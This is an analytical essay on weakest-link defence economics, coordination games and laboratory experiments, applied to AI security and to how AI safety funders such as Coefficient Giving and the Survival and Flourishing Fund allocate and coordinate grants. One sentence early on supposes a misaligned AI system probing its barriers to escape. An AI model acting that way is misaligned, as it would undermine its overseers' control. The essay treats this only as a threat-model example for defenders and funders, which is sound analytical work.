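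An attacker who can see every defence and use any entry point creates a strict weakest link, even where random failures would not. Maximin is reasonable against such an attacker, although it is too pessimistic for earthquakes. Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, proposes a similar minimax criterion for defenders who don't know what terrorists intend. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, shows that a defender who moves first should minimise the attacker's maximum gain, even if the attacker's gains don't equal the defender's losses.

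In AI safety, this reasoning applies better within a route, such as misuse or loss of control, than between routes. A terrorist who wants a pathogen can look for both the laxest AI model and the laxest DNA synthesis firm, and a misaligned system trying to escape might probe its barriers in the same way. But nobody chooses whether the world will end by misuse or by loss of control. A funder deciding between the two faces something closer to chance, and should put more weight on how much each grant achieves. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) studies a government facing a mix of strategic and non-strategic attackers, and real criminals are probably a similar mix.

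Attackers may also value targets differently from defenders. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) describes a model in which the defender moves first and the attacker, having seen the defences, strikes the one target with the largest aᵢ × pᵢ. Here aᵢ is the value the attacker puts on target i, and pᵢ is the chance that an attack on it succeeds. The defender doesn't know the aᵢ values, which is a reason to hedge. Bier remarks that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, since terrorists may not be able to get the virus.

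Guarding one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so a target can be too secure. Suppose an attacker is certain to make one attempt, with either a chemical or a biological weapon. A successful chemical attack would do 10 units of harm, and a successful biological attack would do 100. A biological attempt works half the time. The value the attacker puts on each type of attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other.

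| Chance that a chemical attack works | Chance that he chooses biological | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 27.5 |
| 100% | 25% | 20 |

Making chemical attacks impossible nearly doubles the expected harm compared with the middle row, because it drives every attacker to the worse weapon. This extreme result depends on an attacker who never gives up. Bier also considers attackers who act only if the expected payoff exceeds some threshold. If that threshold is 0.25 in this example, making chemical attacks impossible raises the expected harm only from about 21 to 25, because some would-be attackers now do nothing. A chemist who knows nothing about viruses might not be able to switch. So developers should still guard against chemical weapons, but when they tighten one safeguard they should check what attackers will switch to.

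A likely next target for a blocked attacker is another company's model. Bier finds that separate owners who each guard their own target spend more in total than a single defender would, because each owner counts diverting the attacker to someone else's target as a success. When one owner's protection also protects others, as when one user's security stops a virus from reaching other users, owners free-ride and spend too little.

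Guarding similar targets one by one stops being worthwhile as their number grows. With a thousand equally attractive targets, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one attacked, but protecting each costs as much as before. Bier suggests that the defender should guard only the few targets that stand out and otherwise make attacks more costly to mount. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also examines spending on borders, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. The AI equivalent might be finding and banning dangerous users, since developers can't anticipate every wording of a dangerous request.

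After 2001, the American government spread security grants without that justification. Bier describes a formula that guaranteed every state 0.75% of the funds for terrorism preparedness, and so distributed 40% of the money without regard to size or risk. A separate programme for the most threatened cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural Washington county complained that it had received equipment it wouldn't use, while Seattle faced the real threat.

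Intelligence about attackers is worth more when it changes how a defender spends her budget. Learning that a terrorist group wants a pathogen is worth little to a defender who already spends everything on biosecurity, but a lot to one who splits her budget between biosecurity and cybersecurity. Bier notes a suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks.

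In Bier's model, the defender also does better by making her defences public than by keeping them secret, because attackers who can see them will avoid the well-guarded targets. The model assumes that attackers know what the defender values and how likely each attack is to succeed. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows of a weakness that is unknown to the attacker. Spending heavily to protect the weak site makes it safer but may also reveal the weakness. An AI developer in that position might announce how strictly it screens requests about pathogens but, until it has fixed the problem, keep quiet about the one kind of request that still gets through.

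## Free-riding and coordination failure in weakest-link games

A defender who controls every safeguard only has to choose a good plan and carry it out. But when separate companies or states each control part of the defence, the best choice for one depends on what it expects the others to do. Economists analyse such situations as games and look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player could gain by changing only her own.

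In a simple example, ten tenants with £10 each share a stairwell. Each tenant's welfare is the money she keeps multiplied by G, the total the building spends on lighting. If G is the sum of all contributions, each tenant does best when the money she keeps equals G, so she gives 10 − G. When all ten do this, 10(10 − G) = G, so G is £9.09 and each tenant pays 91p. If each paid £5 instead, the building would have £50 for lighting and everyone's welfare would triple. But a tenant who then withheld her £5 would double the money she kept, while the lighting budget would fall only to £45.

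*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proved under very weak assumptions that a game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium. The tenants therefore have no better stable outcome to move to unless the game changes, for example if the landlord adds £5 to everybody's rent.

Now suppose that each tenant lights her own landing and the stairs are only as safe as the darkest landing, so G is the smallest contribution. If everyone is paying £5, a tenant who cuts her payment to £4 lowers G by £1 for everyone, including herself. Her welfare falls from 25 to 24, so she no longer gains by free-riding. But everyone paying £2 is also stable, because a tenant who raised her payment to £3 would have less money and no more safety.

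Cornes and Hartley prove that under the weakest-link rule any equal contribution is an equilibrium, as long as it does not exceed the lowest level any player would choose for the whole group. For the ten tenants, that means anything from nothing to £5. If one of them had only £6, she would choose £3 for everyone, and the upper limit would fall to £3. The main danger is therefore coordination failure, in which a group settles on one equilibrium although every member would prefer another.

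Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives a version with only two levels of effort. The table shows one player's payoff.

| Her effort | Everyone else chooses high | At least one other player chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |

High effort is the better choice only if a player thinks it at least 50% likely that everyone else will choose it. She needs to be 50% confident in a single partner, but 95% confident in each of 14 others who choose independently. So a large group can fail even though every member wants the high outcome and knows that the others want it too. Economists call this doubt about what other players will do "strategic uncertainty".

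### Weaker links bring free-riding back

The milder weaker-link rules remove the coordination problem but still lead to a poor outcome. Cornes and Hartley show that the game has a single equilibrium when ρ, which sets how far one contribution can replace another, is below 1. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the rule becomes the strict weakest link, and the equilibrium approaches a level below the best one available under that strict rule. The equilibrium also gets worse as more players join.

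In the tenants' case the limit is 91p, the same as when contributions add up. With these preferences, each of n tenants with wealth w gives w/(n + 1) for every value of ρ up to 1. Each tenant therefore gives £3.33 when there are two, 91p when there are ten and about 10p when there are a hundred.

This happens because, when ten equal contributors face any of these smooth rules, a tenant who raises her gift by a tiny percentage raises the total by only a tenth of that percentage. She bears the whole cost of the increase and gets little of the effect. Under the strict rule, an increase does nothing, but a cut of 1% lowers the total by 1%. This asymmetry sustains equal contributions, and even a slightly milder rule removes it. Cornes and Hartley find an opposing effect when ρ is low enough. A higher total then makes a player's own contribution more productive, so she gives more when others do,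 although the equilibrium stays low.

This matters for AI because independent risks are weaker links, with a ρ of 0. If ten countries each had to prevent an independent accident at home, and any one accident would harm them all, then in the model each would spend too little even if it trusted the other nine completely. They would need a treaty that penalised low spending. Reassurance that the others would do their part might be enough if an attacker could always find the least guarded country, which is closer to the strict weakest-link rule.

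### Whose incentives set the level

Unlike the tenants, AI developers differ in how much they would lose from a failure and how much they would have to pay to prevent one. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian considers computer systems whose reliability depends on several parties' efforts. He finds that when efforts add up, or when only the best effort counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets it.

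Suppose a system fails with probability e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts under the rule. Each of two companies pays $1 million per unit of effort. A failure would cost the first company $20 million and the second $5 million. Acting alone, the first would reduce the chance of failure to 1/20 and the second to 1/5.

| Rule | Company that sets the level | Chance of failure if each acts alone | Chance that is best for the two together |
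|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or best shot | The one with $20 million at stake | 5% | 4% |
| Weakest link | The one with $5 million at stake | 20% at best | 8% |

The best joint plan accepts more failures under the weakest-link rule because both companies have to pay for every improvement. The gap between what the companies would do alone and what is best for them jointly is also much wider, and it exists only because they differ. Varian shows that if the parties are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, however many parties there are.

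When the cost of effort varies between parties, the number of parties does matter. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding parties makes the system more reliable, since one of them will probably have low costs. Under the weakest-link rule, it makes the system less reliable, since one will probably have high costs. By that reasoning, each new company that can train a dangerous model increases the chance that at least one company will consider good security unaffordable.

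The law can change these incentives, but the right kind of liability depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure pays for the harm, however careful it was. Varian finds that this works when efforts add up, because one party should do all the work. Under the weakest-link rule both parties have to take care, and one that expects full compensation has no reason to. He recommends a negligence rule for this case, under which a court sets a standard of care and only parties that fall short of it pay. In the example, a court could set the standard at the effort that brings the chance of failure down to 8%. If the company with $5 million at stake fell short, it would be liable for the other company's $20 million loss in a failure as well as bearing its own, so it would do better to comply. Each company would also know what effort to expect from the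 other, which would help them settle on the best equilibrium.

### Fifteen students and a minimum

Laboratory experiments can test whether people find the good equilibrium without a court's help. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best shot. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When they chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the theoretically recommended outcome.

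The best-known experiment on simultaneous choice is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford describes how groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and then learned the group's minimum. In each round a student earned

60 cents + 20 cents × the group's minimum − 10 cents × her own effort

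Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The researchers then varied the cost of effort and the size of the group.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Large group, effort costs 10 cents a level | 72% chose the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Same large group, effort free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
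| Same large group, cost restored | 84% chose the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | 90% chose the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | No clear trend |

The students clearly understood the game, because nearly all of them chose 7 once it carried no risk. But when the cost returned after several rounds of near-perfect coordination, effort collapsed faster than it had the first time. This suggests that a temporary subsidy may not create a lasting habit of cooperation.

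The pairs did better when they stayed together, probably because a patient player could keep choosing 7 until her partner followed. In a group of 15, one person's example has much less influence, and the others see only the minimum, so they can't tell whether she chose 7. Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main problem, though, since announcing everybody's choices made little difference in the sessions where the researchers tried it.

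In a companion experiment, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and groups of nine nearly always settled at their initial median. One cautious person can lower a minimum but not a median, so this result suggests that the aggregation rule, not just group size, caused the collapse.

Crawford considers these results easy to replicate and cites similar findings from other laboratories. However, a later survey of coordination experiments concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. The large groups at Texas A&M faced an unusually hard version of the problem because they had many players, effort was expensive, and players could not talk to each other.

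### What can restore effort

Letting one player move first can help players coordinate. Varian shows that when players move in turn under the weakest-link rule, the only equilibrium is the best one. The first player knows that the others will match her effort up to the level they want, so she has no reason to choose less than the least willing of them would accept. A developer could lead in this way by publishing its security measures before its rivals choose theirs. But when reliability depends on the sum of efforts, the first player can commit to doing nothing and leave the work to others, so reliability is the same as when everyone moves at once, or lower.

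Subsidies help less in large groups than one might expect. In Crawford's two-level game, a player in a group of 15 had to be 95% confident that each of the others would choose high effort before choosing it herself. If a sponsor paid half the cost of everybody's effort, she would still need to be 91% confident, and 81% even with a 90% subsidy. The risk would vanish only if effort cost nothing, as was the case for the Texas students.

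By the same arithmetic, starting small is more promising. Two players need only be 50% confident in each other. Once they have a record of high effort, they need only be 50% confident in a third player. She has to trust both of them, but she can look at their record. A security agreement among AI developers might therefore work better if it starts with two or three companies and adds members one at a time than if it waits until fifteen will sign together.

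Recent evidence supports the idea that doubt about other players causes coordination failure. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* that a model based on this doubt predicted when players in repeated games would cooperate without an agreement, including when the number of players changed. When the researchers gave players an explicit coordination device, which removed the doubt, the model no longer predicted the outcome. Their games did not use the weakest-link rule, so the findings support this explanation of the Texas results but do not replicate them.

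Talking is the simplest such device, but its value depends on what people can credibly say. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) imagine two countries trying to keep weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them in the less guarded country. Each country knows its own costs but not the other's. Even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, because a low-cost country holds back in case its partner has high costs, which would waste the extra effort.

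Suppose two countries have costs between 0 and 1, with low costs more likely (the chance of a cost below c is √c), and the benefit of a protection level G is G − G²/2. By Barbieri and Malueg's equations, the average protection level in the best equilibrium is one third when the countries don't know each other's costs, and rises to one half if both disclose their exact costs first. They find that honest disclosure is an equilibrium in that case. The country with higher costs gets the level of protection it prefers, and the one with lower costs would like more but can't get it by misreporting. If security concerns allow only a rough message about whether costs are likely to be high or low, honest disclosure is no longer an equilibrium, presumably because each country would rather report low costs to encourage the other.

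### When nobody knows how much is enough

The students in Texas knew what each level of effort would earn, but in AI safety nobody knows exactly how good a developer's security must be to keep out a determined thief. A laboratory experiment in Vienna tested the effect of such uncertainty on groups of ten students. Each student had 20 tokens, and everyone in the group lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to give at least the threshold amount. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20.

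The students played once without communicating. They then joined new groups, made non-binding pledges, and played again without knowing the outcome of the earlier round. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Threshold per person | Weakest link, no pledges | Weakest link, pledges | Sum, no pledges | Sum, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
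| Anywhere from 10 to 20 | 2% | 15% | 37% | 50% |

With a known threshold and pledges, the weakest-link groups did very well, because 15 was an obvious number to aim for and nobody gained by giving less. They did much worse when the threshold was uncertain. Even when the students knew it lay between 14 and 16, the success rate with pledges was only 46%. Under the sum rule, uncertainty had no statistically significant effect, though with about ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

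The weakest-link groups failed even though they gave no less on average. After the pledges, 5% of the students facing the wide range gave nothing. If 5% of people give nothing, about 40% of ten-person groups and almost all hundred-person groups will contain at least one of them. In the experiment, 40% of groups were certain to fail because someone had given less than 10.

The pledges worked partly because students kept them. With a known threshold, 77% of those in weakest-link groups gave exactly what they had promised. In an earlier experiment of similar design, where contributions were added together, people pledged about as much but gave only about half of it. Those players had practice rounds first, in which they may have learned that others broke their word. Developers who have watched rivals abandon safety promises may be more like those players.

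Other experiments also find that an uncertain threshold can do harm when contributions are summed. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, all the groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally made success less likely, especially when players didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

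Another option is to reduce the uncertainty. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), groups provided the good 12 percentage points more often when players could obtain private information about the threshold. Letting players see whether their partners had obtained it added another 11 points, mainly when both had. This suggests that AI developers should test their defences and tell others that they have done so. A published security standard could have a similar effect by giving companies a single target, as long as it isn't set below what safety requires.

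### Money or help in kind

A party that can't rely on its weakest partner may be able to strengthen it. Barbieri and Malueg note that Vicary and Sandler studied weakest-link games in which players can give each other money or help in kind. The earlier example of two countries with wealth of 9 and 1 shows what the choice depends on. If each country's welfare is its protection multiplied by the wealth it has left for other things, the options compare as follows.

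| What the rich country does | Protection | Its own welfare | Poor country's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives 2.33 in cash | 1.67 | 8.33 | 2.78 |
| Provides the protection itself at the same cost | 2.25 | 10.13 | 2.25 |
| Provides it at a 50% higher cost | 1.8 | 8.1 | 1.8 |

The poor country spends half the cash on things other than protection because it has other needs. Direct help all goes to protection, but the poor country then stops paying the 0.5 it would have spent anyway. The rich country does better to provide the protection itself unless this costs over 43% more than it would cost the poor country. The poor country prefers cash in either case.

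The same considerations apply when a government wants a small AI developer to protect its model weights. The developer may spend a cash grant on a bigger training run. Government engineers are harder to divert to other work, but they may take much longer than the company's own staff to understand its systems. A grant that pays only for specified security work has some of the advantages of both, provided someone can check the work and the company wouldn't have paid for it anyway.

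Neither kind of help does much for a partner that has enough money but doubts that the others will do their part. The Texas students all faced the same costs, and extra money would have given them no reason to choose a higher effort. Each needed to believe, with good reason, that the other 14 would choose it too.

### From students to foundations and states

The experiments are good evidence that a shared interest isn't enough to produce a good outcome, but we can't infer much from them about how often foundations or governments would fail. The students at Texas A&M could earn between about $6 and $35 in a two-hour session, and they had no way to warn, pay, inspect or sue the person who chose 1. Governments can do all of these things, although they also keep secrets and answer to voters. The few large foundations that fund a small field probably resemble the fixed pairs more than the groups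 of 15, because they deal with each other year after year.

The fixed pairs in the laboratory took up to seven rounds to reach the highest effort level, and each bad round cost them a few dimes. But players facing a catastrophe can't count on a second round, so they would have to build trust beforehand on smaller matters, such as sharing reports of minor security failures.

Each student controlled only one link, much as a developer guards only its own weights. A foundation that can pay for work on any route faces a different kind of game, which Crawford illustrates with two drivers who meet at a crossroads. They do well only if one goes and the other stops. Similarly, two foundations that can each afford to fund one of two neglected routes do well only if they choose different ones. If they choose at random, they will fund the same route half the time, however much they trust each other.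 A traffic light solves the drivers' problem by showing whose turn it is. The foundations may only need one of them to announce its choice before the other decides.

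## Who pays for AI safety work and how funders coordinate

In AI safety, other foundations most need to know what Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, chooses to do. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expected the 2026 figure to pass $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

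The fullest comparison of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals. The table gives the bulletin's figures, many of them estimates, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grantmaking staff | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Public grant lists for 2025; announced plans for 2026 |
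| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Mostly donors' gifts made on its advice; the 2026 target comes from a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | The 2026 figure is an upper limit and includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | 12 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | Published recommendations |
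| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 | Estimate and private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | 8 | Mixed |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient funds an organisation that makes its own grants, but Manifund doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much.

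Commitments also differ from annual spending because a grant can cover several years. Coefficient's recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. So $1 billion of commitments in 2026 will pay for work well beyond that year. Coefficient's public lists are also incomplete. They show $324 million from its AI fund in 2025, less than the $351 million it says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks.

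The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest new donor of 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. The German investor Jan Beckers, a smaller new donor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a new public database of projects seeking money, predicts billions more in funding, partly from employees of AI companies. The database's creators want donors to use it, so they have an interest in that forecast.

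### Governments and companies

Government spending is harder to add up because institutes combine grants with their own research and testing. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from government, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This money covers alignment research grants but not the institute's other work. The project chose 60 grantees from more than 800 applications in its first round. In the United States, two federal research agencies offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

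Companies have also pooled money. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million backed by AI developers and charities. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to safety and security research in the UK. Laboratories can't use this computing power to pay salaries.

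None of this includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, for which there is no reliable public total. A company that published one would have to decide what to count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so the same engineer's salary could be counted as safety or product development. Comparisons between philanthropic and company spending on safety are therefore mostly guesswork.

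### Alignment, misuse and governance

The published figures don't divide neatly into the three areas that matter for the weakest-link argument. The closest are these:

| Area | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and other technical work | $351M from Coefficient in 2025, including security and fieldbuilding | About 600 in 2025 |
| Misuse | $65M from Coefficient for biosecurity in 2025, and over $150M in 2026 by September | No separate count |
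| Governance | No separate total | Part of about 500 in non-technical work |

The staff figures are full-time equivalents from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Its author had earlier estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold. One reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing. The author replied that he had included those he could find that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to it, and promised to add the others.

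Dividing the money in the first table by these 1,100 people gives over $500,000 per person for 2025, which is high for a salary with overheads. Multi-year grants, expensive computing and the missing organisations could all help explain the figure, but it suggests that combining the two counts would give unreliable estimates of how much each area spends per researcher.

The misuse row is the least satisfactory because biosecurity includes dangers unrelated to AI, while some technical AI work, such as making models refuse dangerous requests, protects against misuse. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees from their websites and put 86% of the money under AI and 7% under biosecurity. Most of that 7% was a single recommendation of $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

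### Two funders, two areas

A donor who sees these figures has to predict how other donors will respond to her gift. Suppose that alignment and misuse are independent risks, each with a 50% chance of survival. A first grant of $100 million in either area raises the chance of surviving that risk to 70%, a second to 80% and a third to 85%, regardless of who makes the grants.

| Grants for alignment | Grants for misuse | Overall survival |
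|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% |

Two funders, Ann and Beth, have $200 million each. They care equally about survival, but each also supports malaria nets and values $100 million of nets as much as nine percentage points of survival. If Ann makes the first grant in both areas of safety work, Beth has no reason to join her. A second grant for alignment would add seven points, which is less than the nets are worth to her. If both funders gave to both areas, survival would rise to 64%. Both would be better off than if each had made only one grant, which would leave survival at 49%, but either could do better still by free-riding, withdrawing and leaving the other to pay.

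If Beth gives $100 million to alignment anyway, Ann can withdraw her own $100 million and buy malaria nets, because keeping her grant now adds only seven points. Survival goes back to 49%. Beth's gift has crowded out Ann's and in effect bought nets. If Ann had reserved her budget for AI safety, she might still leave alignment to Beth, but she would put her money into work on misuse, and survival would be 56%. So a funder who leaves an area because somebody else covers it may be free-riding or helping to balance funding across AI safety, depending on where her money goes next.

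The second problem appears if Ann and Beth each have only $100 million and regard it as worth 11 points when spent on nets. A grant for alignment or misuse alone adds ten points, so neither will make one if the other doesn't. But once one area has its grant, a grant for the other adds 14 points. If each funds a different area, the chance of survival is 49%, both are better off than before, and neither would want to withdraw.

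This is a coordination failure, and it is easier to fix than free-riding. Once Ann convinces Beth that she will fund alignment, Beth will want to fund work against misuse. With free-riding, Ann's promise to keep paying lets Beth avoid contributing.

Crowding out among actual donors is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a funder would otherwise have done. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur, was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, which recommended $34.3 million of grants. In 2026 Moskovitz joined with $29.0 million and Tallinn provided $34.1 million. Tallinn clearly didn't cut his contribution by anything close to what Moskovitz added. But he might have increased it if Moskovitz hadn't joined, because the round attracted more applications.

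The danger is easier to see for a single organisation. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in October 2026. If Coefficient covers the rest of a fixed budget, the smaller gift saves Coefficient $451,000 and buys no extra work at Epoch. If Coefficient's grant doesn't depend on what others give, the smaller gift lets Epoch do more.

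In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a member of the fund's 2026 evaluation panel complains that the panel paid too little attention to this possibility, which donors call funging. According to the post, Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip organisations it fully supports and fund good projects it can't or won't support. This kind of withdrawal is useful, but it requires the smaller donor to know what the larger one intends.

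### Turning opinions into grants

The most elaborate method in use is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the rules for its 2026 round describe the main steps:

1. An applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, which one of about 40 people can approve quickly from a personal budget. Receiving one guarantees a place in the main round.
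2. Evaluators, called recommenders, assess the applications. For each one, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do as the grant grows.
3. Recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values giving each of them another dollar to allocate.
5. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money and turns the curves into proposed grants.
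6. The funder makes final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender is dividing $1 million between two projects. She thinks the next dollar for project A is worth 10 at first, falling steadily to zero once A has $1 million. She thinks the next dollar for project B is worth 6 at first, falling steadily to zero once B has $600,000. She would give A the first $400,000, at which point another dollar is worth 6 to either project, and split the remaining $600,000 evenly. A would get $700,000 in total and B would get $300,000.

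This works well when the projects are independent. But each curve describes the value of money to one application, so it can't show that one project becomes more valuable once another has its grant. If project A tests models for dangerous abilities and project B helps regulators act on the results, funding A should raise the whole of B's curve. Recommenders can discuss this and redraw their curves, but the software doesn't adjust them automatically. It could therefore fund two excellent projects in the same area and leave a project that complements them without money.

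The process also doesn't follow a planned division of the money. Besides a main panel, the fund has smaller panels of recommenders interested in freedom and fairness. In 2026 it expected the freedom panel to allocate $2 million to $4 million, but the panel ended up with $31 million, nearly half the total. These panels represent different outlooks rather than different routes to catastrophe, so the change is little evidence of how funding is balanced between routes. But it shows that allocations can change a lot when they depend on which evaluators persuade the funder.

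The evidence on quality is mostly testimony. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a panel member guesses that the fund achieves over half of what a better system could with the same money. One colleague had drawn curves that assigned no value to giving any applicant more than $1.7 million, and changed them after an argument. The post also describes buggy software, a five-month wait for decisions and a workload far above the promised 30 hours. According to a reply from the fund's side, recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and Speculation Grants had paid out over $8 million in two months to projects that couldn't wait. Another recommender endorsed the criticism. The accounts of these two unhappy evaluators are reliable evidence that the process was tiring, but not of how much good its grants did.

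### Splitting the bill

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop software for the S-process, announced a successor to it for use by many donors. In the system described in *Lightcone Commons*, donors rank projects or evaluators in the order they would fund them. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the smaller of the amounts they want it to receive. The donor who wants it to receive more pays the rest.

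Suppose one donor has a budget of $10 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays $66,667 and the smaller pays $33,333. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone, bringing its total to $83,333.

If one donor changes her plan, the others can change theirs, and the round closes only when all approve. Donors then have two months to send the money, and anyone who doesn't is barred from later rounds. This could solve part of Ann and Beth's free-riding problem. The second grant for alignment was worth seven points to each but cost nine, so neither would pay for it alone. If they split it, each pays only four and a half, and Beth has a reason to stay because if she drops out, Ann will too.

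The rule works less well for the first grants in each area, which Ann would make by herself. Beth can rank them last, pay nothing and still benefit. Bill-splitting is most useful for projects that no donor would fund alone, and it can't make donors reveal how much they want the projects that one of them would. Habryka expected the first round to move $15 million to $25 million, and by November the organisation expected about $45 million. That suggests donors like the arrangement, but the organisation had not yet published the grants, and some of the money would probably have gone to AI safety anyway.

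Older ways of coordinating require donors to agree on less. In a pooled fund, donors give their money to one group of grantmakers, as more than a dozen do with Astralis. This keeps them from accidentally funding the same work twice, but each donor still decides how much to give, so free-riding remains possible. In a co-funding call, several funders agree on a subject and publish one application form, which saves applicants time and lets all the funders see the same proposals. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners offered up to $10 million in this way for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. By November, nearly three months after the call closed, the five funders had announced no grants.

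Sometimes several funders support the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's backers. Having several backers makes the group less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't show that the funders divided the work between areas, or that total funding would have been smaller if one had stayed out.

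### Matching pledges and lists of gaps

A donor can also make her gift depend on somebody else's. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let applicants take some or all of their money as a matching pledge. The matching rate is the number of dollars the fund pays for each dollar from outside donors. To collect a $100,000 pledge in full, a recipient must raise $100,000 at a rate of 1, about $33,000 at a rate of 3, or $200,000 at a rate of 0.5. The software rated applicants higher if they accepted these terms, because their grants would bring in other money. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended.

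Matching suits the second of Ann and Beth's problems. Ann can promise $100 million for alignment if somebody gives the same amount to work on misuse. Beth's gift to misuse work then secures Ann's grant too, and together they add 24 points, far more than the 11 Beth would get by giving to nets. But the fund's pledges match gifts to the same organisation, so they encourage donors to share its costs but don't directly balance funding between areas. A pledge to fund testing only if another donor funds regulation would do that.

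It is unclear whether matching attracts new money. A donor who already planned to support an organisation can claim the match without giving more, and one who switches from a similar charity reduces that charity's funding. The fund's announcement gives the size of the pledges but not how donors responded. *SFF is very suboptimal* adds that recommenders learned the details only at the end and probably left many settings at their defaults, so the pledges may not have reflected their views.

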